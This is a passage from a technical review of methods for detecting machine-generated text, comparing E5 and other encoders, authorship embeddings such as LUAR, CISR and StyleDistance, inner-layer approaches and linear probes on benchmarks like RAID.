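|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.2% | 89.0% |
| F1 | 0.653 | 0.887 |
| AUC | 0.697 | 0.976 |

Zhou, Liu and Zhan don't explain what "raw" means, so it's unclear how much of this gain came from changing the encoder. E5 outputs a vector, so they needed another step to get a label. They may have added an output layer with random weights, as standard software does when someone loads an encoder as a classifier. If so, the table compares an untrained classifier with a trained one. A layer with random weights is as likely to rank machine texts below human ones as above them, and different weights would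 have given a different AUC.

Alternatively, they may have trained the output layer and left the encoder unchanged. In that case, 0.697 would measure how well a simple classifier does on fixed E5-small vectors. Accuracy and F1 are nearly equal, which slightly favours this reading. All E5 vectors share a large common component, so a random output layer would often give most texts the same label, and accuracy and F1 would then differ widely. Logistic regression on fixed vectors from the same training texts would show how much fine-tuning added.

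Zhou, Liu and Zhan also don't identify their test set. RAID's training data contain only 13,371 original human documents, so most of the 80,000 human texts are probably altered copies of these. If they split off their test set at random, versions of the same document could be in both the training and test sets.

### The RAID benchmark

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built the RAID benchmark from about 2,000 human documents in each of eight domains: news, Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, recipes, Reddit posts, poetry, book summaries and film reviews. Eleven language models wrote counterparts from the documents' titles: GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4, the chat version of Llama 2, and both the base and chat versions of Cohere, Mistral 7B and MPT-30B.

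The researchers also varied how the models chose each token, either always taking the most likely one or drawing one at random according to its probability. Where the software allowed, they repeated both methods with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. They then altered the texts in eleven ways, such as paraphrasing them, adding misspellings or replacing letters with lookalikes. The resulting dataset has more than six million texts.

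The repetition penalty lowered detection rates by up to 38 percentage points. On news articles, the perplexity-based detector Binoculars detected every GPT-4 text generated by choosing the most likely token at each step, but only 0.1% of Mistral texts generated by random sampling with the penalty.

The E5-small detector has a second accuracy figure, 93.9%, on RAID's public leaderboard because of how RAID scores detectors. For each detector, the evaluation program sets the threshold at which it wrongly flags 5% of human texts, then reports the share of machine texts it catches. The leaderboard's "accuracy" is therefore recall at a 5% false positive rate. Ordinary accuracy would mean little here because RAID has roughly 40 machine texts for every human one.

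The 89.0% in the table above is a different measure on different texts, with an unknown threshold, so the rise from 89.0% to 93.9% is not an improvement. The AUC allows a rough comparison. If the scores of human and machine texts followed normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.976 would correspond to catching about 88% of machine texts at a 5% false positive rate. The higher leaderboard score suggests that RAID's test texts were easier than the ones Zhou, Liu and Zhan used, perhaps because theirs included short tweets. RAID's separate thresholds for each domain may also have helped.

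### Small encoders on RAID

*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that RAID's organisers ran on their benchmark. The table shows the percentage of machine texts that selected entries and baselines detected at a 5% false positive rate. It also includes ModernBERT-base, a later type of encoder, which Tabularis fine-tuned and submitted to the leaderboard separately.

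| Detector | Unaltered texts | With altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa (Leidos) | 99.3 | 97.7 |
| Pangram | 99.3 | 97.7 |
| ModernBERT-base (Tabularis) | 99.0 | 98.2 |
| RoBERTa-large (USTC-BUPT) | 98.1 | 92.7 |
| ALERT | 91.8 | 82.6 |
| RoBERTa-base (LuxVeri) | 81.3 | 80.1 |
| Binoculars | 79.0 | 71.3 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa-large detector | 55.7 | 51.3 |

Small encoders can evidently get close to the maximum score. ModernBERT-base has 149 million weights, and DistilRoBERTa is smaller still. The ModernBERT detector still catches 93.1% of AI-generated texts at a stricter false positive rate of 1%. The E5-small detector catches 93.9% at a 5% rate, which is respectable but lower than the best of these detectors at the same rate. Tabularis also trained on nearly 11 million texts, about 48 times as many as the E5-small detector had.

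The training method can matter more than the starting encoder. DistilRoBERTa caught 18 points more unaltered text than LuxVeri's larger RoBERTa-base. Another team tried to train XLM-RoBERTa to depend less on domain, and it caught only 3.2%, less than the 5% expected from guessing. ALERT, which uses authorship training, includes a 7-billion-parameter relative of E5-mistral but did worse than several much smaller encoders. Comparing different teams' entries is therefore a poor way to judge whether E5 is a good starting point.

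A high RAID score is also a limited achievement in 2026, because the test set has the same domains and generators as the training set, and all eleven generators date from 2023 or earlier. The benchmark measures whether one detector can learn many known sources at once, and several detectors now do this almost perfectly.

### Multilingual E5 on Arabic

*GATech at AbjadGenEval Shared Task* (Khamis, 2026) describes a detector built for a 2026 competition on Arabic text by fine-tuning multilingual E5-large on 2,649 human and 2,649 machine texts. Its F1 on the test set was 0.75. If that set was also balanced, the result is modest, because flagging every text would score 0.67.

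Khamis also tried to improve on average pooling with three methods that learn how to combine the encoder's outputs. Weighted layer pooling learns how much each layer should count. Attention pooling learns which tokens matter, using eight sets of weights. Gated fusion learns how to mix the results of different pooling methods. He tested them in two combinations:

| Pooling | Test F1 |
|---|---|
| Average of the token vectors | 0.75 |
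| Weighted layers and attention | 0.71 |
| Weighted layers, attention and gated fusion | 0.70 |

His explanation is that the learned methods need more data. Attention pooling produces eight vectors of 1,024 numbers and condenses them into one, which takes about 8.4 million new weights. The model has to learn these from scratch with only 5,298 texts, whereas the encoder's weights are pretrained. The explanation is plausible, but the differences are small, and Khamis didn't test any of the three methods alone. He also couldn't use his development set to choose between them, because all the variants scored perfectly on it and the paper gives its size as two samples.

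The human texts in the training data average 632 words and the machine texts 303. Average pooling removes length itself, but the encoder can still pick up signs of it. The detector reads at most 512 tokens, so it cuts off many human texts mid-argument but sees the conclusions of more machine texts. It could learn to recognise conclusions instead of machine prose. Khamis acknowledges that the model may partly rely on length. Testing a rule based only on word count would show how much of the 0.75 can be reached without an encoder.

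### Does E5 make a better starting point?

Guo and colleagues made the most direct comparison, fine-tuning eleven encoders on the same data with the same settings. They used the Deepfake collection, which has human texts from ten domains and machine texts from 27 language models. Their loss is contrastive, like E5's, but groups texts by origin. It trains the encoder to give the most similar vectors to texts by the same model, then to texts by models from the same company, then to texts by any language model. Human texts should be the least similar to machine texts. They also add an ordinary classification loss.

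These are the average recall scores for seven of the encoders:

| Starting encoder | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 77.43 | 94.53 |
| E5-base | 72.88 | 94.65 |
| SimCSE-BERT-base | 68.22 | 94.13 |
| RoBERTa-base | 77.91 | 95.04 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa-base | 66.44 | 96.15 |
| BERT-large | 75.65 | 95.32 |
| GTE-large | 65.77 | 95.20 |

Before fine-tuning, the plain masked language models do better than all the embedding models. This agrees with the STEB results, where BERT's distances reflected origin more than E5's did. Fine-tuning nearly eliminates the difference. E5-base finishes 0.39 points behind RoBERTa-base and 0.12 points ahead of BERT-base, a gap about the size of the sampling error on a test set of 57,000 texts.

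Contrastive training on text had no consistent effect on scores. SimCSE, which trains an encoder to match two slightly different vectors of the same sentence, raised RoBERTa's score by 1.1 points and lowered BERT's by 0.4. Changing the detection method had a larger effect. When Guo and colleagues replaced the nearest-neighbour lookup with the trained classification layer, the SimCSE-RoBERTa detector's score fell from 96.15 to 93.19. The encoders might therefore rank differently with ordinary fine-tuning.

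The comparison also covers only familiar domains and generators, where nearly every encoder does well. Encoders can differ more on unfamiliar text. Baidya and colleagues fine-tuned several encoders on one of two question-and-answer collections, HC3 and ELI5, and tested them on both. When the training and test texts came from the same collection, BERT and RoBERTa both had AUCs above 0.99. When trained on HC3 and tested on ELI5, BERT had an AUC of 0.949 and RoBERTa 0.974. When trained on ELI5 and tested on HC3, BERT had 0.908 and RoBERTa 0.966. E5-base starts from BERT, so it may share this weakness unless its training on text pairs from the web corrected it.

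The same experiments show that training an encoder to spot replaced words, which may help prepare DeBERTa for detection, doesn't guarantee an advantage after fine-tuning. ELECTRA, an older encoder also trained this way, had an AUC of 0.960 from HC3 to ELI5, slightly better than BERT's but below RoBERTa's.

Guo and colleagues did not test DeBERTa or XLM-RoBERTa, so their results don't show how E5 compares with either. *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2025) uses mDeBERTa-v3-base as its baseline for multilingual detection, citing earlier work that found it the best of the smaller encoders. The only encoder Khamis tried was multilingual E5-large, which starts from XLM-RoBERTa-large. Fine-tuning both models on his Arabic texts, with the same settings and several random seeds, would show whether the E5 training helped.

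## Embeddings trained on authorship instead of meaning

Authorship embeddings, unlike fine-tuned detectors, can separate human from machine text without any machine text in training. They use the same kind of loss as E5, but each pair consists of two texts by the same author instead of, say, a title and its article. Training then rewards the model for capturing whatever stays constant in a person's writing.

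### LUAR

Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, introduced an authorship embedding now called LUAR. It takes a collection of short texts by one author, such as 16 Reddit comments, and outputs a single vector of 512 numbers. Each training batch has 256 collections, two from each of 128 random authors. The model is trained to match each collection with the other one by the same author among the remaining 255. The loss is InfoNCE with a temperature of 0.01, the same as E5's. LUAR starts from a semantic embedding model, Reimers and Gurevych's SBERT, so its vectors differ from SBERT's largely because of the pairs it is trained on.

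In the earlier example with 1,000 topics and two styles, paired texts always shared a topic but matched in style only 60% of the time, so topic was worth 6.91 nats and style 0.02. Suppose instead that two collections by one author share a topic 20% of the time and match in style 95% of the time:

- Topic: 0.2 × ln 200 + 0.8 × ln 0.80 = 0.88
- Style: 0.95 × ln 1.9 + 0.05 × ln 0.1 = 0.49

Real authors have many habits, and each independent habit adds to the evidence of who wrote a text. But topic still helps a model tell authors apart, because two authors picked at random rarely write about the same subject.

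LUAR's reliance on topic therefore depends on the range of topics its training authors write about. Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues trained separate versions on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction, and checked how often the right author appeared in the first eight search results. The Reddit version succeeded for 68.9% of Amazon reviewers, while the Amazon version succeeded for 23.7% of Reddit users. They attribute the Reddit version's better transfer to Reddit's larger number of authors and greater variety of topics.

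### CISR and the choice of negatives

CISR, from Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, controls topic through the negatives. It learns from triples: a Reddit comment (the anchor), another comment by the same author, and a comment by someone else in the same conversation as the anchor. The loss is

max(0, d(anchor, same author) − d(anchor, other author) + 0.5)

where d is 1 minus the cosine similarity. It reaches zero once the other author's comment is at least 0.5 farther away than the same author's. Since the wrong answer comes from the anchor's own conversation, sharing a topic with the anchor doesn't mark a comment as the right answer.

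CISR pairs each anchor with a random second comment by the same author, and 27% of these second comments come from the same conversation as the anchor. Later papers often incorrectly describe CISR as pairing texts by one author on different topics.

Wegmann and colleagues also trained versions with other negatives. The first two columns of results give the AUC for judging whether two comments have the same author. The last column gives the share of cases in which the model matches a sentence with one in the same style rather than with a paraphrase in a different style.

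| Negatives in training | Test against random authors | Test within a conversation | Style over content |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, no authorship training | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Random authors | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Same subreddit | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Same conversation | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

The version trained against random authors performs best when topic can help, but its AUC falls by 0.19 when the test removes that help, compared with a fall of only 0.02 for the version trained within conversations.

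The model could have learned a different shortcut, pushing apart texts on the same subject whatever their style. This would lower the loss because the text by a different author always comes from the anchor's conversation, while the text by the same author usually doesn't. Wegmann and colleagues think the model didn't learn this, because penalizing a shared subject would help in one authorship test and hurt in the other, and the model does about equally well in both.

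Comments clustered by their CISR vectors fell into groups that differed in habits such as leaving out the final full stop, writing "i" for "I", and using straight or curly apostrophes. E5-base and E5-large ignore capitalisation, so they can't distinguish "i" from "I".

### StyleDistance

Two comments in one conversation can still say quite different things. Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) controlled meaning more closely in *StyleDistance* by having GPT-4 write pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning, one with a certain style feature and one without it. They used 100 pairs for each of 40 features, such as contractions, emojis and the active voice.

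In the example for the active voice, the anchor is an active sentence about a leather accessory. The right answer is an active sentence about tropical diseases, and the wrong answer is the anchor rewritten in the passive. A model that matched by meaning would pick the wrong answer. The wrong answer paraphrases the anchor in this way in half of the triples and paraphrases the right answer in the other half. The main released model was trained on an equal mix of these triples and CISR's.

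Patel and colleagues repeated the style-over-content test with emojis as a fifth feature and weighted all five equally, which lowers CISR's score. LUAR scored 0.03, CISR 0.22 and StyleDistance 0.29, so even StyleDistance chose the sentence with the same content 71% of the time.

None of this training directly rewards recognising machine text. GPT-4 wrote all three sentences in each synthetic triple, and Reddit users wrote all three in the others, so knowing whether a machine wrote a sentence never helps the model pick the right answer.

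### How much topic remains in LUAR

Results on longer samples suggest that LUAR is more than another semantic embedding, despite its score of 0.03. In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) used a program to paraphrase collections of texts, then searched for other collections by the same author and measured the mean reciprocal rank, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

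| Embedding and source | Original wording | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| LUAR, Reddit | 0.263 | 0.026 |
| SBERT, Reddit | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| LUAR, Amazon | 0.266 | 0.025 |
| SBERT, Amazon | 0.165 | 0.069 |

LUAR lost its whole advantage once the original wording was gone, so that advantage can't have come mainly from topic. In another experiment, the researchers hid all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs during training. This removed nearly half of the tokens, but search results usually got only slightly worse. The researchers concede that the vectors probably still contain some information about topic.

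Length probably explains much of the conflict with the sentence test. A single sentence shows few of its author's habits, while a collection of 16 comments shows many more, often across several subjects. The paraphrase competing with the right answer also shares many of the sentence's words.

### Detecting a generator from a few examples

An authorship embedding can treat a language model as one more author. Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations*, built a detector on this idea:

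1. Collect a few texts from the generator of concern. A teacher could prompt a chatbot for five essays.
2. Use LUAR to turn them into one reference vector.
3. Turn a group of texts from an unknown source into a second vector.
4. Flag the source if the cosine between the vectors is above a threshold.

The method needs no classifier training. The main version of LUAR was trained on comments that five million Reddit users posted from 2015 to 2019. The test used Amazon reviews, scientific abstracts, peer reviews, WikiHow guides and Wikipedia articles, with counterparts generated by ChatGPT, Llama 2 and other models. Each text had at most 128 tokens, and the reference and unknown groups had the same number of texts.

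The scores cover only false positive rates up to 1%. They run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. Doubling a score and subtracting 1 gives roughly the average recall over those false positive rates.

| Method | 5 texts | 10 texts |
|---|---|---|
| LUAR, trained on Reddit, Twitter and Stack Exchange | 0.886 | 0.968 |
| LUAR, trained on Reddit | 0.868 | 0.958 |
| ProtoNet | 0.871 | 0.948 |
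| CISR | 0.839 | 0.933 |
| LogRank | 0.764 | 0.775 |
| SBERT | 0.621 | 0.716 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 0.602 | 0.587 |

With five texts, the Reddit version of LUAR caught about 74% of the machine samples and SBERT about 24%. The study didn't include E5, but SBERT, like E5, learned to match texts by meaning. The comparison with LogRank, which measures how well GPT-2 predicts each word, and OpenAI's detector favours the embeddings, because those two methods used no examples from the generator.

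ProtoNet is a RoBERTa model trained on GPT-2 and OPT output to match texts by source. With five texts, it narrowly beat the Reddit version of LUAR, which contradicts the paper's claim that style representations outperformed everything else. LUAR came that close without any machine text in its training, so features that distinguish one person from another evidently also distinguish people from these generators.

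The results vary by domain. With five texts, LUAR scored 1.000 on Amazon reviews but only 0.705 on Wikipedia. It scored 1.000 even though the Amazon prompts had asked the models to imitate a particular reviewer's style. CISR did no better than SBERT on WikiHow, where both scored 0.659.

### How much text the method needs

Most people who want to check a text have just one. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, ran the same kind of test with a single example:

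| Method | 1 text | 5 texts |
|---|---|---|
| LUSR | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| LUAR, trained on Reddit | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| CISR | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| SBERT | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Binoculars, the perplexity-based detector, scored 0.69 without any examples, which is an average recall of about 38%, compared with 20% for LUAR with one example. LUAR can treat the paragraphs of a long document as separate texts, which might help with a single long essay, but the few-shot tests used separate documents.

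When Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues cut ten texts to 32 tokens each, LUAR scored 0.909, SBERT 0.809 and CISR 0.797. SBERT had scored only 0.716 with up to 128 tokens per text, and they don't explain why it did better with less text. It is therefore unclear how much of an advantage authorship training gives on short texts.

LUSR, the strongest embedding in the table, needs no author labels. A language model paraphrases a Reddit comment, and a second model then learns to reconstruct the original from the paraphrase, a fixed SBERT vector of the original, and a style vector that the LUSR encoder computes from the original. The paraphrase and the SBERT vector supply the meaning, so training pushes the style vector to capture the wording that the paraphrase changed. This may prepare LUSR for detection more directly than authorship training does, because the encoder learns to record what distinguishes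 a person's text from a machine's paraphrase of it.

### A linear classifier on LUAR vectors

Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*, tested fixed LUAR vectors on much newer generators. Their human texts are 162 short personal pieces, such as thank-you letters and wedding vows, two each by 81 people. They compared these with four sets of 324 texts, four for each person:

| Compared with human texts | AUC, LUAR vectors | AUC, length alone |
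|---|---|---|
| Drafts by o4-mini | 0.999 | 0.818 |
| The same drafts, edited by the participants | 0.971 | 0.565 |
| Imitations by Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.952 | 0.517 |
| Imitations by GPT-5.5 | 0.931 | 0.880 |

Opus and GPT-5.5 had been given one text by the person they were imitating. For each set, Maier and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on texts from about four-fifths of the people and tested it on texts from the rest, rotating until everyone had been in the test group. No person's texts were in both groups, so the classifier couldn't succeed by memorizing individuals.

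With 512 coordinates and about 390 training texts, a linear rule can fit almost any labels. Retraining with shuffled labels to check for this lowered the AUC on new people to between 0.47 and 0.49, close to chance. The original classifiers had evidently learned a real difference.

Maier and colleagues conclude that the GPT-5.5 result is mostly due to length, since length alone gives an AUC of 0.880. But a classifier trained on the Opus imitations reached an AUC of 0.913 on the GPT-5.5 ones, and one trained on the GPT-5.5 imitations reached 0.888 on the Opus ones. Length was almost useless for recognising Opus, so the classifier trained on Opus probably relied on something else, and much of the GPT-5.5 signal may be stylistic.

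The experiment shows that authorship vectors contain a strong detection signal. It included no semantic embedding, so it doesn't show that this signal is stronger than the one in E5's vectors. Its 162 human texts are also too few to measure a false positive rate of 1% reliably, since 1% of them is fewer than two texts.

### Authorship vectors and trained detectors

Authorship vectors are most useful when a generator is new and only a few examples of its writing are available. A conventional detector can do better when it has thousands of labelled texts from the same sources. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews compared the two on MAGE, a collection with 27 generators. Classifiers that looked up the nearest labelled texts scored 0.65 with LUAR vectors, 0.66 with StyleDistance and 0.58 with CISR, again at false positive rates up to 1%. A fine-tuned Longformer, a relative of RoBERTa for longer texts,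 scored 0.81. In the few-shot test, which used texts from a different collection, the same Longformer scored only 0.58, compared with 0.87 for LUAR with five examples.

Examples from the generator being detected seem to matter as much as the embedding. Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues also trained a small neural network on fixed LUAR vectors, using texts by people and by GPT-2 and OPT. It scored 0.855 on new texts from those sources, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 0.967. Both fell to about 0.54 on texts from Llama 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

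Authorship training isn't always necessary for detection. In Rivera Soto and colleagues' STEB benchmark, DeBERTa-v3-large beat every style embedding on the main detection score without it. DeBERTa-v3-large was trained to spot words replaced by another model, which may have helped.

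## Detection from inner layers and selected directions

Most detectors built on fixed embeddings use the vector from the encoder's last layer. This may not be the best choice for E5, because the contrastive loss acts directly on the average of the last layer's token vectors. Training therefore favours topic over wording most strongly in that layer, and earlier layers may keep traces of wording that the last one has weakened. On other models, researchers have tried using the inner layers and removing the parts of a vector that cause a classifier to make errors on unfamiliar text.

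### Text Fluoroscopy

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Text Fluoroscopy* that the last layer represents abstract meaning. Human and machine texts on the same subject have similar meanings, so a classifier trained on this layer fits the subjects in its training set and does badly on others. The first layer represents little more than individual words. They expect the layers in between, where the model combines words into sentences, to provide the best evidence of whether a text is machine-generated.

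Their method picks a layer separately for each text:

1. Run the text through the encoder and take the last token's vector at every layer.
2. Turn each vector into a probability for every possible next word, using the output step that a language model normally applies only to its last layer.
3. For each inner layer j, measure how far its predictions are from those of the last layer N and those of the starting layer 0: KL(q_N ‖ q_j) + KL(q_0 ‖ q_j). KL is the divergence that also appears in E5's distillation loss.
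4. Pass the vector from the layer with the largest sum to a small neural network, which classifies the text.

The encoder is gte-Qwen1.5-7B-instruct, a 7-billion-parameter embedding model from Alibaba's GTE family. Yu and colleagues don't say how Alibaba trained it, but the original GTE's training closely followed E5's, so this model was almost certainly trained contrastively too.

They trained the classifier on the first 200 entries of HC3, a collection of answers by people and ChatGPT, and tested it on news articles, stories and answers to biomedical questions. The table gives the average AUC over the three kinds of text. Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker version of DetectGPT that needs no training, was the best of the other methods.

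| Generator | Text Fluoroscopy | Layer 30 for every text | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.967 | 0.962 | 0.961 |
| GPT-4 | 0.979 | 0.972 | 0.906 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.959 |

The lead is substantial only for GPT-4. Choosing a layer for each text also adds little, since always using layer 30 loses at most 0.7 points and cuts the time per text from about 0.5 seconds to 0.08.

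### Is the last layer the problem?

Detection improved with depth up to about layer 30 of the model's 32 layers and declined only afterwards. This supports a narrower claim than the paper makes. The last couple of layers seem to lose something useful for detection, but the best evidence is near the end of the model, rather than in middle layers that represent something between wording and meaning.

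Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other encoders. These are average AUCs over all three generators and all three kinds of text:

| Encoder | Last layer | Selected layer |
|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2-7B (embedding model) | 0.880 | 0.946 |
| stella_en_1.5B_v5 (embedding model) | 0.879 | 0.913 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B (generative model) | 0.757 | 0.844 |

GPT-Neo wasn't trained as an embedding model, yet it gained the most from using an inner layer, so contrastive training can't be the only thing that makes a last layer worse for detection. A generative model's last layer serves to predict the next word, which may displace other information in a similar way. The selected layer didn't always help. On biomedical answers by ChatGPT, stella scored 0.661 with the selected layer and 0.697 with its last layer.

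The classifier may also have contributed to the overfitting, because it has about 4.7 million weights and was trained on only 200 entries. Logistic regression on the same last-layer vectors would have shown how much of the overfitting comes from the layer itself.

### Deleting coordinates, heads and concepts

Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024), in *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, stay with the last layer. They average its token vectors and train logistic regression on the result, but first they remove information that they expect to mislead the classifier. They tried three kinds of removal:

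- **Coordinates.** A program trains the classifier on one domain and tests it on a second, then deletes the coordinate whose absence helps most. It repeats this until one coordinate is left, and runs the search again with the domains swapped. The coordinates to delete are those that both searches marked as harmful.
- **Attention heads.** Each layer of RoBERTa-base has 12 heads, parallel units that mix information between tokens. The program sets the output of chosen heads, or of a whole layer's heads, to zero.
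- **Concepts.** A method called LEACE takes a labelled property, such as the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, and shifts the vectors so that every value of the property has the same average vector. No linear classifier can then predict the property better than a constant guess.

The tests used two collections. One, from the SemEval-2024 competition, has five domains and five generators. The other, GPT-3D, has Wikipedia, Reddit and Stack Exchange texts with counterparts by GPT-4o and an older GPT-3.5 model, davinci-003. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy, in percent, on text from sources absent from its training data:

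| Removed | New domain, SemEval | New generator, SemEval | Any new source, GPT-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 82.8 | 70.1 |
| All heads in layer 1 | 76.0 | 82.6 | 72.9 |
| All heads in layer 4 | 74.6 | 83.7 | 72.0 |
| Top-level sentence structure | 75.1 | 83.1 | 73.1 |
| Selected coordinates | 74.5 | 82.6 | 72.8 |
| Selected heads | 74.3 | 80.0 | 79.2 |

Most gains are between one and three points. The abstract's figure of up to 14% comes from BERT, where deleting selected coordinates raised accuracy on new GPT-3D sources from 71.1% to 85.2%. But Kuznetsov and colleagues searched for harmful coordinates using Wikipedia and Reddit texts from GPT-3D, two of the three domains in the test, and selected heads using validation texts from every domain and generator. No such texts would be available for truly unfamiliar domains or generators. When they applied the coordinates chosen for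 RoBERTa on GPT-3D to SemEval, accuracy on new domains rose by 1.5 points, with a confidence interval from −0.8 to 5.8.

Erasing sentence structure is more convincing, because it needs no texts from the target domains. It also suggests why a classifier that relies on sentence structure fails when the domain changes: the structural differences between human and machine texts on Wikipedia are not the same as those on Reddit. The coordinates deleted from BERT held much of the same information. Without them, a classifier's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 36.7% at predicting a sentence's top-level structure, and from 73.8% to 44.1% at predicting its length.

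Three of the concepts concern errors: two neighbouring words in the wrong order, a word replaced by an ill-fitting one, and two swapped clauses. Erasing any of them lowered average accuracy on new generators by 0.6 or 0.7 points, and by as much as 4.1 in one case. This is consistent with the idea that training DeBERTa to spot replaced words prepares it for detection. Silencing the heads in layer 1 helped on average, but its effect on single pairs of domains ranged from −7.1 to +18.9 points. The effect of erasing information about individual words ranged from −8.5 to +11.0 points.

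Removing components barely improved the generative models. Disabling layer 1 cut accuracy on new GPT-3D sources from 86.7% to 78.0% in Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion weights, and from 80.5% to 56.3% in the smaller MiniCPM. Unmodified Phi-2 was still slightly better than BERT after the coordinate removal that helped BERT most.

### Linear probes on every layer of Llama-3-8B

In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a model's inner vectors. They combine all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, a generative model from Meta, instead of choosing one. Each layer produces a vector of 4,096 numbers per token.

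1. Run a text through the model and keep the last token's vector from each layer.
2. Apply principal component analysis to each layer. This rotates the coordinates so that the first component captures as much as possible of the variation among the training texts, the second as much as possible of the rest, and so on. Keep the first 100.
3. Train logistic regression on each layer and scale its weights to length 1, which gives a direction v.
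4. Score a new text by averaging h · v over the layers, where h is the text's reduced vector in that layer.

A second version joins the reduced vectors into one list of 3,200 numbers and trains a single probe on it.

The tests cover four domains from DetectRL, four languages from the MultiSocial collection of social media posts, four generators from RAID, and four writing tasks from the Wikipedia benchmark TSM-Bench. For each of these 16 settings, Quaremba and colleagues drew 1,500 training texts and 500 test texts, half of them human-written. They compared the probes with 16 other detectors, eight of which they class as training-free.

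On familiar text, the layer-averaged probe matched or beat every other detector in all 16 settings, with AUCs from 0.896 to 1.000. Its largest lead was on Wikipedia paragraphs that a person began and a model extended, where it scored 0.942 and the next-best detector, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, scored 0.754.

To test unfamiliar text, they trained on one subset of a benchmark and tested on another subset of the same benchmark. Averaged over each benchmark's four subsets, the AUCs are:

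| Detector | New domain | New language | New generator | New writing task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, layers averaged | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Probe, layers joined | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Text Fluoroscopy | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

The layer-averaged probe beats the best trained detector in each setting by 0.4 to 11.9 points, and by 5.7 on average. The "+11 AUC" in the abstract is close to the maximum lead. Binoculars, which needs no training, beats the probe in one of the 16 settings, scoring 0.931 against the probe's 0.927 on text by Cohere's models. These tests vary one thing at a time. For example, when a probe trained on arXiv abstracts is tested on Yelp reviews, the domain changes but the generators stay the same.

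Text Fluoroscopy ran on Llama-3-8B here instead of its original encoder, and its results on the Wikipedia tasks look like a malfunction. Even on familiar summaries, its AUC was 0.28, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. These scores are therefore weak evidence about how well inner layers work for detection.

The probes came close to their best AUC with only 10 to 100 training texts, while RoBERTa needed far more. In the main version of this experiment, all 1,500 texts had already gone into the principal component analysis, but a repeat without that step gave the same result. The finding applies only to familiar text, from one subset of each benchmark.

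Results by layer partly support Yu and colleagues. AUC rose steeply up to about layer 5 for familiar text and layer 10 for unfamiliar text, then levelled off. For unfamiliar text, it fell slightly in the final layers. On the Wikipedia tasks, using only the last layer scored 3.6 to 7.7 points lower than averaging all 32, and using only the first scored more than 30 points lower.

The probe scored 2 to 16 points lower with averaged token vectors, which E5 uses, than with the last token's vector. In Llama, the vectors for early tokens draw only on the beginning of the text, while in E5 every token's vector draws on all of it, so this result is not evidence against E5's pooling.

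### The shape of the machine-text region

Quaremba and colleagues also examined how the vectors of human and machine texts are spread out in each layer. One of their measures, anisotropy, is the share of the variation that lies along the single most important direction:

anisotropy = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

where σ₁² is the variation along the first principal component, σ₂² along the second, and so on. In most middle and later layers, machine texts had higher anisotropy than human ones. They also scored lower on two measures of how many directions the vectors make use of, and on intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many numbers are needed to describe a vector's position among its neighbours. The machine texts occupy a narrower and simpler region. The pattern recurred in every collection they tried, though less clearly where the texts came from several generators or included deliberate alterations.

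They offer this as a plausible explanation of why a linear rule works so well, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the averages of the two groups also have to differ. If the machine texts formed a tight cluster in the middle of the human ones, all these measures could come out the same and no linear rule could separate the two groups. In Llama, the averages do differ. On a plot of the first two components, human and machine Wikipedia texts form separate groups from layer 6 onwards.

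More flexible classifiers did worse than the linear one on both familiar and unfamiliar text. A linear boundary is evidently good enough, but the result doesn't prove that the true boundary is linear, because flexible classifiers overfit more easily.

Quaremba and colleagues compared the 16 probe directions at layer 16. Directions from the same benchmark were very similar, and those from different benchmarks were moderately similar. This suggests that some features of machine style are shared across benchmarks and others are specific to each one. The researchers don't claim to have found a universal direction, since other properties of the texts may vary along with authorship, and they haven't shown that the direction has a causal effect in the model. The method works with texts from any generator, but it requires access to the inner vectors of the model that reads them, so closed models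 can't be used as readers.

The size of the reading model has a fairly small effect. On the Wikipedia tasks, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights raised the AUC by 1.3 to 4.8 points, and one with 0.6 billion lowered it by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

### How to find the direction

*SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) averages the token vectors in each of GPT-Neo's 32 layers and takes the cosine between that average and a direction that separates human from machine text. Logistic regression on the 32 cosines then classifies the text.

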